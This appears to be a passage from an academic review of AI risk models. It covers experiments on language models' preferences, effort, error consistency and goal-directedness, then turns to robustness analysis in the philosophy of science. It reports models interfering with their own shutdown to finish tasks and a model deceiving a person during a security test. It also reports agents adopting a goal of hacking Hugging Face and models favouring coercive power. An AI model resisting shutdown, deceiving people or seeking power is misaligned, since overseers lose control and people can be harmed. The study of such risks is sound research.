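In the toy models, one utility function accounts for everything the agent does. A ranking that only predicts answers to questions about preferences accounts for much less. Wang and colleagues made the choices more realistic by requiring each language model to perform the task it chose. The language models avoided tedious work. For example, they chose shorter tasks when the work was alphabetising than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

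Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They told seven models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, the sponsor would fund an outcome. Each model got one prompt with an outcome near the top of its own ranking and another with an outcome near the bottom. Other language models then judged which piece was better, without knowing which prompt had produced it. Further comparisons changed other parts of the prompt.

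| What one prompt had and the other lacked | Comparisons it won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model prefers, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| A description of the model as "world-class", instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of none | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, since chance alone would give 50%. The effect of the appeal rules out two explanations for this, that the models were already doing their best and that the judges couldn't recognise better work. The models' work did get worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore consequences altogether. But developers had probably trained them to avoid helping with such causes, so this effect needn't come from a general habit of weighing outcomes.

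The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Arguably, a model trained to work equally well for everybody should also ignore who benefits, as a good translator would. Either way, the fitted utility function didn't predict how hard the model would work. Mazeika and colleagues report that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when they could answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire, but naming a painting is closer to stating a preference than to acting on one.

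### Systematic and random failures

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test how often language models fail like that. They give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the total error that comes from variance. In their coding experiments, the correct result is to pass every software test.

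| How the agent fails | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same two tests in every run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Each test at random, 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Each test at random, 2% of the time | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 98% |

The first two agents fail equally often, but only the first fails consistently. The third is ten times as reliable as the second but has higher error-incoherence, so a high value doesn't mean an agent is erratic overall.

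Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of these settings, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

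As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The arithmetic in the table could explain part of the trend on the hardest questions, because an agent that fails at random gets a higher score just by failing less often. The arithmetic is less likely to explain the result about length, since models do worse on the questions they reason about longest.

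A smaller experiment resembles the toy models more closely. Hägele and colleagues trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimisation procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This result is relevant to Hubinger and colleagues' worry about learned optimisers, but the networks were tiny and had only one objective to learn.

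The paper concludes that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Several critics thought this went too far. Under RobertM's post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name for a measure of only whether errors are consistent across attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

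*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the comparison of short and long attempts. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one, so the extra variety might come from the questions rather than from the models. The correlation between length and variety would still matter to someone who relies on long attempts, but it would be weaker evidence about how models pursue goals.

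Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, defended the link to alignment by arguing that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true only if the test measures that outcome. A system that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave makes no errors in the test, so it adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

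Even a system that misbehaves can look inconsistent if researchers score the wrong feature. Suppose an agent in the lobby should accept shutdown but always goes through the door and then picks an exit at random. A third of its squared error is variance if researchers score its final place, but none is if they score whether it avoided shutdown. The theorems about power predict this kind of pattern, in which agents with different goals take the same intermediate step.

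The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched them well. They expect bias to dominate in capable models whose developers rewarded the wrong thing. Their results therefore count against the idea that capable models generally fail by pursuing a stable goal of their own, but don't address the badly chosen proxies in the toy models by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Marklund and colleagues.

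### Using less than full ability

A system can also fall short of the idealised agent by not trying hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

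One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose two random blocks would give 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 17 cm by measuring as well as it can but actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is the 1.5 cm it gained over random choice divided by the 2 cm it could have gained, or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does its best.

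The researchers tested each model's abilities separately to estimate what it could do. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but the model could measure a block more than once. For a 9 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine is off by about 0.3 cm. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before carrying on.

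Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a stable property. That property isn't simply skill, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when they also had to choose which one to build. Telling a model to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but not fully so.

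The language models tested all date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length but couldn't evaluate them systematically, because they often generated fake replies from the environment. All the tasks involved stacking blocks.

A low score may also mean either that the model pursues its assigned goal weakly, or that it pursues a mixture of that goal and others from its training, such as keeping answers short. In the second case, the model could be perfectly maximising something the researchers didn't measure. A high score doesn't establish which goal the model is pursuing either, because *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems improve. A capable system with a different goal may do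 its assigned work well because doing so serves that goal.

### Objectives that come from the prompt

An agent with a fixed objective should resist changes to it, and Mazeika and colleagues found something like this in models' answers. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and compared how much the model valued each future with how strong the original preference was. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. The goal-preservation argument predicts this, but Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that models actively resist change. Models might also give the same answers by imitating people, who write about losing their deepest values as a misfortune.

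Developers can change these preferences. In the same paper, retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios. Prompts can also change how hard a model works, as the appeals in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did.

Agents can also adopt goals from each other. Levine describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after another agent supplied it. The new goal may only be a means to an older one, such as finishing an assigned task, so adopting it doesn't prove that an agent's final goal has changed. But someone who knows only the agent's original instructions may not be able to predict what it will do.

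Toy models that add up rewards usually discount them by the same factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Mazeika and colleagues offered language models 1,000 dollars now or another sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a *hyperbolic* curve much better than a constant discount, and the hyperbolic fit was better for more capable models. A simple hyperbolic rule divides a sum by one plus the number of months of delay. Offered 1,000 dollars now or 1,500 in a month, an agent that follows this rule takes the 1,000, because the 1,500 is worth only 750 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about 77 and 107, so it prefers to wait for the 1,500. A year later it will switch to the 1,000, although it still follows the same rule. An agent with a constant $\gamma$ never switches in this way. The experiment didn't follow any model through time, however,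 so it shows a pattern in answers about money, not that a model would abandon a plan.

### Tests of survival and power

Schlatter and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether models avoid shutdown. In the simplified version that Benavoli and colleagues give, a model has three tasks and learns during the first that it will be shut down when it starts the next. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with it to finish their work.

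A model can resist shutdown without valuing its survival. It may have given the instruction to complete its tasks more weight than the one about shutdown. This explanation is partly compatible with instrumental convergence, which also predicts that an agent will protect itself in order to finish an assigned task. But once no task is left, an agent that resisted only to finish should accept shutdown, while one that values its own survival should still resist.

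Most models resisted shutdown *more* often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and usually takes precedence over what the user writes. This complicates both accounts, because a model that ranked instructions by their authority should have resisted less, and the resistance of an agent with a settled preference for survival shouldn't depend on where the instruction is. Imitation of stories about machines that refuse to be switched off might produce this sensitivity to context, but testing that explanation would require varying how closely the situation resembles such stories.

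Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for the reasoning behind instrumental goals, using 20 small invented situations. Each had two starting points, which led to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, and the starting points lead to the good one 70% and 20% of the time, an agent that values the starting points only as means should value them at 7 and 2. More capable models fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. This supports the idea that capable models recognise what is useful, which is closer to Thorstad's Goal Realization than to Goal Pursuit.

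The same study found that the desire for power did not generally increase with capability. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI system power without coercion, whatever their capability. More capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, although some still favoured it. The theorems about power would not have predicted that difference, because they don't distinguish coercive from peaceful ways of keeping options open. Developers train models to reject coercion, which may explain the answers but doesn't show what a model would do if coercion were useful.

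Incidents outside such experiments are harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a person during a cyber-security test while pursuing its assigned goal. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls this "anecdotal evidence" of instrumental goals, and says that other security incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic aren't direct evidence of them. "Anecdotal" is fair, because a single incident has no comparison in which the model had a different goal or no reason to deceive anyone.

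### Which assumptions fit more capable models

As language models become more capable, their stated choices fit expected-utility maximisation better, at least over a wide range of models. Their behaviour in general doesn't yet fit it, because the utilities inferred from those choices failed to predict how well the models worked. More capable models also make fewer errors and so come closer to optimal behaviour, but their remaining errors on hard tasks don't become consistently more systematic. The most skilled models don't always make the fullest use of their skills.

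Measurements give mixed support to the assumption that an AI's objective is fixed. Larger models express more opposition to having their values changed, but retraining and prompts still change what models prefer and do.

There is only indirect evidence on whether language models store their goals separately from their abilities. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity with a simple statistical tool, and the predictions were better for larger models. This shows that the network contains information about its preferences, but it doesn't show that the network stores them in a part that somebody could replace without affecting its abilities. Testing that would require changing one goal and checking whether the model's knowledge, skills and other preferences stayed the same.

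None of these experiments tests whether an MDP is a good model of the world language models act in. The hyperbolic choices about money are evidence against one common way of adding up rewards, but an MDP can use other scoring rules. Completeness also remains untested, and it matters more for the shutdown results because a model with preferential gaps could pass most of these tests and still have no reason to go through the door.

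## When agreement among models counts as evidence

Several toy models of AI risk reach similar conclusions, but each contains assumptions that are probably false, so it is unclear whether their agreement counts as evidence. Biologists and economists face the same problem with their own models. In philosophy of science, *robustness analysis* means changing a model's assumptions and checking whether its result still holds. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much evidence it provides when the result does hold.

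### Levins and the broad niche

Much of the argument goes back to *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Richard Levins, a biologist, thought a full description of a changing population might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would take a lifetime each to measure. Even if a computer could solve the equations, the answer would mean nothing to anybody. Biologists therefore simplify, and then they can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification.

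Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. He summed this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", a phrase philosophers still quote.

Levins's main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions. One model has two habitats, and each type of animal does worse the further conditions are from its ideal. Another has a continuous range of environments and a fixed amount of fitness to spread over them. Both predict broad niches when conditions vary over time. But both also calculate the best possible population and leave out genetics, so their agreement might come from that. Levins therefore added a third model, in which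 a single gene with two variants limits the populations that can arise. Enough variation in the environment broadened the niche in that model too.

He also described a result that fails. The standard equation for a population of size $x$ is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\,\frac{K-x}{K},$$

where $r$ is the rate of increase and $K$ is the number the environment can support. Biologists can derive from it that a higher $r$ leads to a smaller average population. The same result holds in a model with many predators and prey and no $K$, which looks like good support. However, Levins traced both results to one feature. In both models a high $r$ speeds up growth when the population is small, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is too large, and nobody intended the second effect when they defined $r$.

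Adding predators from outside can reverse the result. If $K$ is 100 and the predators remove animals at a per-capita rate of 0.2, the population settles at 60 when $r$ is 0.5 and at 80 when $r$ is 1.

### Comparing models is not an observation

In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that Levins seemed to offer a way to confirm claims without observation. *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins 1993) reports the three cases they distinguished. If we know one of the models is true and all of them imply a result, the result is true. If we know all of them are false, their agreement doesn't make the result true. If we don't know whether any of them is true, the result remains unproven. The first case hardly ever applies to modellers who deliberately simplify.

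*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023), a handbook chapter, illustrates the problem with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed members of two groups on a checkerboard and let them move if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Separate neighbourhoods formed even when everyone was content with a third of their neighbours being from their own group. Suppose a modeller varies how far the residents look around them and gets segregation at every distance. She can conclude something about a real city only if she has reason to think that one of these versions is right about it. If house prices matter and every version leaves them out, the agreement among the versions doesn't support a conclusion about the city.

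Levins replied that a useful model is partly true and partly false, and that sorting models into true and false ones misses this. He called the shared part of the models $C$ and the parts that vary $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on. If $C$ implies the result $R$ when combined with $V_1$, and again when combined with each of the others, then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } V_3 \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; R.$$

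If the variable parts cover every possibility, $C$ implies $R$ by itself. They seldom do, but the more they cover, the more confident a modeller can be that $C$ usually leads to $R$. She uses observation to choose the core and to test its predictions. This is a good reply to the objection that she is doing science without observation, but it also means that comparing the models supports only the claim that $C$ leads to $R$. Somebody still has to find out whether $C$ is true.

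### Five forecasts

The intuition that agreement is evidence comes mainly from witnesses and instruments, and a small calculation shows when it is right. Suppose a fish stock has a 0.3 probability of collapsing. Each of five forecasting models has a 0.8 probability of predicting a collapse if the stock will collapse, and a 0.4 probability if it won't. All five predict a collapse.

If the forecasts are independent given whether the stock will collapse, their effects on the odds multiply. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) explains this for evidence in general. Each "yes" doubles the odds of collapse, because a "yes" is twice as likely if the stock will collapse (0.8) as if it won't (0.4). The odds start at 3 to 7, and five doublings raise them to 96 to 7, a probability of 0.93. If the five models always give the same answer as each other, perhaps because they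 run the same code, the odds double only once and become 6 to 7, a probability of 0.46.

In practice, we may not know which case we are in. With a 70% chance that the models always answer together, the probability of five "yes" answers is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.658$$

if the stock will collapse, and $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.4^5 \approx 0.283$ if it won't. The first is about 2.3 times the second, which raises the probability of collapse to 0.50.

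| Relation between the five models | Probability of collapse after five "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.93 |
| 10% chance that they always answer together | 0.77 |
| 70% chance that they always answer together | 0.50 |
| Always answer together | 0.46 |

Even a 10% chance that the models share a common source greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. Five independent models would all be wrong about a healthy stock only about 1% of the time, so a small chance of a shared error can make it the likelier explanation when all five give a false alarm.

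A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split one. In the case where the models have a 70% chance of sharing a source, five "yes" answers put the probability of collapse at 0.50, but four "yes" answers and one "no" put it at 0.70. The disagreement shows that the models are independent, because models that shared a source would all give the same answer. Five "yes" answers raise the chance of a shared source from 70% to 92%.

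### Pseudo-robustness

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the optimistic version of this argument in 1981. If each of $n$ methods is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, all of them are wrong at once with probability $p^n$. Five methods that are each wrong a fifth of the time would all be wrong together about 3 times in 10,000. Wimsatt also warned that researchers may assume independence on too little evidence. When the agreement comes from something the methods share, it is only *pseudo-robust*.

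Stegenga and Menon describe a case from biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers saw a new structure inside bacteria and named it the mesosome. They saw it in samples prepared in several ways, under both electron and light microscopes, and apparently in living bacteria treated with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes from several species and spent years trying to work out what they did. Most scientists now think the structures were artefacts, partly because of new ways of preserving bacteria for the microscope.

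Stegenga and Menon argue that methods should be independent in their controversial assumptions but can share well-established ones. Two microscopes, for example, may both depend on the wave theory of light, but physicists have tested that theory so thoroughly that the shared assumption isn't a concern. The number of shared assumptions is therefore a poor guide to how much agreement is worth, because one doubtful assumption can weaken the evidence more than many safe ones.

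### How a proof differs from a witness

A forecasting model with a good record resembles a witness because its answer depends partly on what is happening in the sea. Stegenga and Menon set models aside in their paper, and a theorem shows why this is sensible. Levins's equations imply broad niches by mathematics alone, and would do so even if every real species in a changing environment had a narrow one. In the fish example's terms, a correct proof gives "yes" with probability 1 whether the hypothesis about the world is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.3 however many theorems agree.

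Orzack and Sober, writing with McLoone, recently made a version of this point. According to Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, they object that philosophers who defend robustness treat tautologies as evidence. A perfect reasoner would already know everything that follows from a model's assumptions, so a new derivation could not change her beliefs.

Lehtinen answers that no modeller is a perfect reasoner. Someone with 8,633 square tiles may not know whether they will fill a rectangle more than one tile wide. When she learns that 8,633 is 89 times 97, she knows that they will, without having made any new observation of the tiles. In the same way, a modeller who derives a result learns how it depends on her assumptions. Lehtinen calls this *non-empirical confirmation*. It strengthens the link from the core $C$ to the result $R$, so any observations that support $C$ support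 $R$ more strongly.

How far this can go depends on how likely the core is:

$$P(R) = P(R \mid C)\,P(C) + P(R \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

Suppose the core has a probability of 0.3, and the result has a probability of 0.2 if the core is false. If new derivations raise the probability of the result given the core from 0.5 to 0.9, the result's overall probability rises from 0.29 to 0.41. Even certainty that the result follows from the core would raise it only to 0.44. If observations then raised the probability of the core to 0.8, with the probability of the result given the core still at 0.9, the result's overall probability would rise to 0.76. A modeller who has already proved her result in several ways should therefore usually spend her time checking the core.

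### Core assumptions and convenient ones

In *Robustness Analysis*, Michael Weisberg (2006) argues that a successful analysis produces a *robust theorem*, which has the form "other things being equal, if $C$ then $R$". He argues that such theorems have some degree of confirmation even without direct evidence for them.

The usual example is the Volterra principle, named after the mathematician who used it to explain why predators had become more common in the Adriatic Sea during the First World War. It concerns a poison, or anything else that kills predators and prey alike. In the original model, prey $x$ and predators $y$ change according to

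$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\gamma y + \delta xy.$$

Both populations stay constant when there are $\gamma/\delta$ prey and $\alpha/\beta$ predators. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, those numbers are 50 prey and 10 predators. A poison that kills both at a rate of 0.1 lowers $\alpha$ to 0.9 and raises $\gamma$ to 0.6, so the constant populations become 60 prey and 9 predators. The poison helps the prey because it leaves fewer predators to eat them.

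The equations assume that prey can't hide and that predators never have enough to eat. Modellers have dropped these assumptions and others, and the principle still held. The core is that more prey help the predator population grow and more predators slow the growth of the prey. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman also found the principle in simulations that follow individual animals and use none of the original equations.

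That last success is less impressive than it looks. Houkes and colleagues explain that Weisberg and Reisman dropped a simpler simulation that didn't show the principle and replaced it with a more sophisticated one that did. They may have had good reasons, but if modellers keep only the models that give the expected result, those models will agree whether or not the result is sound.

*Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni 2012) explains which changes to a model are worth making by distinguishing *substantial assumptions*, which describe the causes a modeller is interested in, from *tractability assumptions*, which only make the mathematics manageable. In economists' models, for instance, firms cluster in one place when transport is cheap, large-scale production saves a lot of money and firms have strong market power. Some of these models assume that the cost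 of transport rises in a straight line with distance, and others that part of the goods "melts" on the way like an iceberg. Neither assumption is accurate, but firms cluster in both versions, so the result doesn't depend on either formula. It may well depend on the realistic assumption, shared by both versions, that transport costs more over longer distances.

Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected that some false assumptions always remain, so this method can never show that a model has found a real cause. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that by this standard, a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would prevent a model from representing gravity at all. They are right that the standard is too strict, but they accept two more important limits. The method is useful only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic, and it can't help a field that never questions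 its core assumptions. They don't think biology or economics is such a field, partly because rival modellers have a motive to show that each other's results are fragile.

A result can also be robust even though its core assumptions are false. Economists can prove that markets are efficient if, among other things, nobody pollutes and everybody has complete information. Real markets don't meet these conditions, and economists use the theorem to work out why real markets are not efficient.

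### Small gains without independence

Kuorikoski and colleagues first defended their view in 2010 by relying on an independence condition. The condition is that, before anyone does the mathematics, learning that a result follows from the core and one tractability assumption should not change how likely it seems that the result follows from the core and another. Margherita Harris argued in 2021 that real cases violate this condition because both models contain the same core, so if the result follows from one, it is more likely to follow from the other. She also rejected the broader argument that agreement among models would be a miracle if their result were false.

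*Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts both criticisms but argues that robustness still has value. If a result still holds when an assumption is replaced, that assumption wasn't necessary for it. Anyone who suspected that the result came from the assumption can drop that suspicion, whether or not the models are independent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a modeller gains. Suppose exactly one part of her model is responsible for its result. She assigns a 50% chance to the core, 30% to a convenient formula, and 20% to a background assumption that all her models share.

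| Suspect | At first | After the result survives without the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The core | 50% | 71% |
| The convenient formula | 30% | 0% |
| The shared background assumption | 20% | 29% |

Her confidence in the core goes up, as the paper argues it should. Her suspicion of the shared assumption goes up in the same proportion, because the test didn't rule it out. Trying ten more formulas won't change either figure. If she had given the formula only a 1% chance to begin with, ruling it out would have barely changed her confidence or her suspicion.

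High confidence requires much more. According to the paper, every assumption in the whole family of models must either be true or be shown to make no difference to the result. Hardly any family of models meets this condition, so the paper defends robustness only as grounds for small increases in confidence. Harris's criticism still applies to anyone who adds up a few such increases and declares the result established.

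### Ruling out rival explanations

If requiring full independence is too demanding, modellers need another way to tell a useful new model from a redundant one. Schupbach (2015), in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, proposes that a new model or experiment adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation for the agreement so far, even if it is otherwise very similar to the earlier ones.

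His leading example is Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. The botanist Robert Brown first saw it in pollen from one wildflower and thought the grains' unusual shape caused it. He then saw it in other pollens, other organic material and finally inorganic particles. Over the next 75 years, other researchers varied the liquid, the container and the surroundings. Physicists eventually concluded that unseen molecules were pushing the particles.

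Most of these experiments had nearly everything in common, so they were far from independent. They were useful because each important change ruled out a possible explanation. The probabilities below are invented, and they rest on the simplifying assumption that exactly one of the four explanations is true.

| Explanation | First flower's pollen | Other pollens too | Inorganic particles too | Other liquids and containers too |
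|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of that pollen | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Something in living matter | 40% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| That liquid or container | 10% | 14% | 33% | 0% |
| Movement inside liquids generally | 20% | 29% | 67% | 100% |

Testing a hundred more kinds of pollen would not have changed the second column, but testing a single inorganic powder more than doubled the probability of the right answer. The probability reaches 100% only because the simplified example lists every rival explanation, which real researchers can't do. Schupbach says that a full account would need to leave room for explanations nobody has thought of. The mesosome researchers also varied many things, but for years they didn't rule out that their own methods were producing the structures.

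Levins's third model passes this test. His first two models ignored genetics, so the broad niche they predicted might have come from that omission. The third included genetics and still predicted a broad niche, which ruled that out. Another model that ignored genetics would have added much less evidence, even if it had looked completely different.

The formal theory that Schupbach later built on this idea treats a new success as nearly certain if the favoured hypothesis is true. Lehtinen objects that this fits only small changes that everyone expects to be harmless. Those changes are the least informative, because a modeller learns most from a change that she thinks could well destroy the result.

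A model that fails to reproduce a shared conclusion can be just as useful as one that agrees. Houkes and colleagues describe simulations of scientists who share their findings. Several kinds of model had supported the same conclusions about how the pattern of communication affects a community's success, but a model in which the scientists exchange arguments did not. Comparing it with the earlier models helped to identify the assumptions behind the difference, and therefore the kinds of research to which the original conclusions apply.

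### Climate models

A climate model's results follow from its equations, but scientists also check those equations against past weather, so the results carry some information about the real climate. Philosophers disagree about what agreement among climate models adds. Elisabeth Lloyd has defended it as a source of confirmation. Harris and Roman Frigg doubt this, and *Derivational Robustness and Independence* agrees that their doubts have some force, because the models contain a very large number of interconnected assumptions and climate policy needs high confidence, not just a small increase in confidence.

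The distinction between safe and doubtful assumptions applies here too. It does no harm that all climate models conserve energy, but a crude treatment of clouds that many of them share could push their predictions in the same direction. (The case for global warming also has support from basic physics and direct measurement, so it doesn't depend on counting models.)

For predictions that are numbers, such as degrees of warming, statisticians can express the overlap as an *effective number* of models. If $n$ models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as reliable as the average of

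$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 20 models and an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 3. Building 80 more models of the same kind would raise it only to 3.3, whereas halving the correlation between the original 20 would raise it to 5.2.

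## Whether the AI risk models are independent of one another

Statisticians can estimate how much climate models overlap by comparing the errors in their forecasts. Most AI risk models produce theorems rather than forecasts, so judging their overlap requires comparing their assumptions.

Five of the models reach alarming conclusions: those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Turner and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Tarsney, and Marklund and colleagues. In each, an agent maximizes a single score or its expected value. If future systems don't behave like that, all five results could fail to apply for the same reason, so together they would be worth little more than one result.

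How much more the models are worth together than one model alone depends on whether we doubt their shared assumptions or the ones specific to each. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the kind of agent the models all assume describes a future system well enough. Each model also has its own assumptions, such as those about regions or decision trees, which hold well enough with some other probability, independently of the rest. The table gives the chance that at least one model applies to the system.

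| Chance that a model's own assumptions hold | One model | Five models with the same agent | Five models with five unrelated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 60% | 98% |
| 50% | 30% | 58% | 83% |

In the last column, each model makes a different assumption about the agent, with its own 60% chance of being right. When the models all share one assumption about the agent, the chance that at least one model is right cannot exceed 60%, however many models there are. Adding four such models barely raises that chance if each model's other assumptions are fairly safe. It nearly doubles the chance if each model is likely to fail for its own reasons.

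### Who has criticised the shared picture

Critics have complained about the field's picture of an agent for over a decade. *Godseed* (2014), a polemic against people it calls "AI eschatologists", lists "tacit assumptions" behind their predictions, including that an AI must be an agent and that it must be autonomous. It objects that a program could be as intelligent as an agent and have no goal except giving correct answers.

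*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that alignment researchers have traditionally expected advanced AI to conform to expected utility theory, even though they know that people often don't. It argues that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), the field's "almost unquestioned north star" was until recently an artificial agent that embodies economic theory.

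Both works also discuss human values, and the shared picture affects how the models represent them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Marklund and colleagues all give the human a utility or reward function and use it to measure how well things go for her. If she can't rank everything she values on one scale, some of the losses in these models have no definite size.

Some contributors to AI safety forums argue that researchers settled on utility maximisers when it was hard to imagine general intelligence of any other kind. They say language models have since made another kind easier to imagine, so a field starting today would probably give maximisers less weight. Other contributors are just as doubtful about maximisers but still worry about AI, because they think the case for concern requires only systems that pursue goals competently in a world that rewards systems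 for gaining power.

These critics mostly attack the assumption itself. The claim that the models' agreement is weak evidence *because* they share the assumption is an inference from the critics' doubts and from what philosophers of science have said about robustness.

Thorstad points out that most of the power-seeking theorems build on Turner and colleagues' model, with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's as the exception. He therefore examines that model in detail and expects many of his objections to apply to its extensions. By the same reasoning, the later theorems by Turner and Tadepalli and by Krakovna and Kramar are not fully independent support for the original. However, Thorstad explicitly sets aside the question of whether AI systems will maximise anything.

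### Nothing from nothing

Thorstad's more general criticism is headed "Nothing from nothing". Many writers present the argument from power-seeking as needing few substantive assumptions about what AI systems are like or want. That would make the argument very strong, since a conclusion that follows from almost no assumptions is hard to avoid.

Thorstad doubts that such an argument exists. He builds on Gallow, who found that an agent with random desires has a few mild biases but no general bias towards power. Thorstad concludes that predicting dangerous power-seeking requires additional assumptions about how a system is built, how it learns and the environment it is trained in.

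If Thorstad is right, each alarming model needs a more substantial assumption than a maximiser with unknown desires to reach its conclusion. The models do have such assumptions, which differ from one model to another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that resources from one region are useful in another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that everything people value competes for the same limited resources. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes. These differences make the models more independent than they seem from their common features alone.

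They also weaken the simplest version of the shared-agent criticism. If expected-utility maximisation implies so little by itself, it can't fully explain why the models agree. A better explanation may be that the models share two assumptions, that the agent maximises a number and that nothing in that number gives people's interests special protection. The second assumption holds in Turner and colleagues' and Tarsney's models because they treat all outcomes alike, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's because the designer leaves something out. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer may be unable to supply enough information to protect what she values.

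### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

If the models agree because they share an assumption, the danger should disappear in a model that drops that assumption. For each of the five assumptions, the table lists at least one model that drops it and shows which of the others that model keeps.

| Assumption dropped or relaxed | Model | What the model keeps | What happens to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
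| Expected utility | Thornley's agent with preferential gaps, placed in the lobby | Fixed preferences, foresight and the same small world | Disappears if there is a gap between shutdown and every other ending |
| Expected utility and optimal behaviour | Turner and Tadepalli's decision rules | Parameters that the modeller can rearrange | Survives for rules that rearranging can redirect, but not for all rules |
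| Fixed objective | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game | Expected utility and an optimal robot | Reverses if the human is reliable enough |
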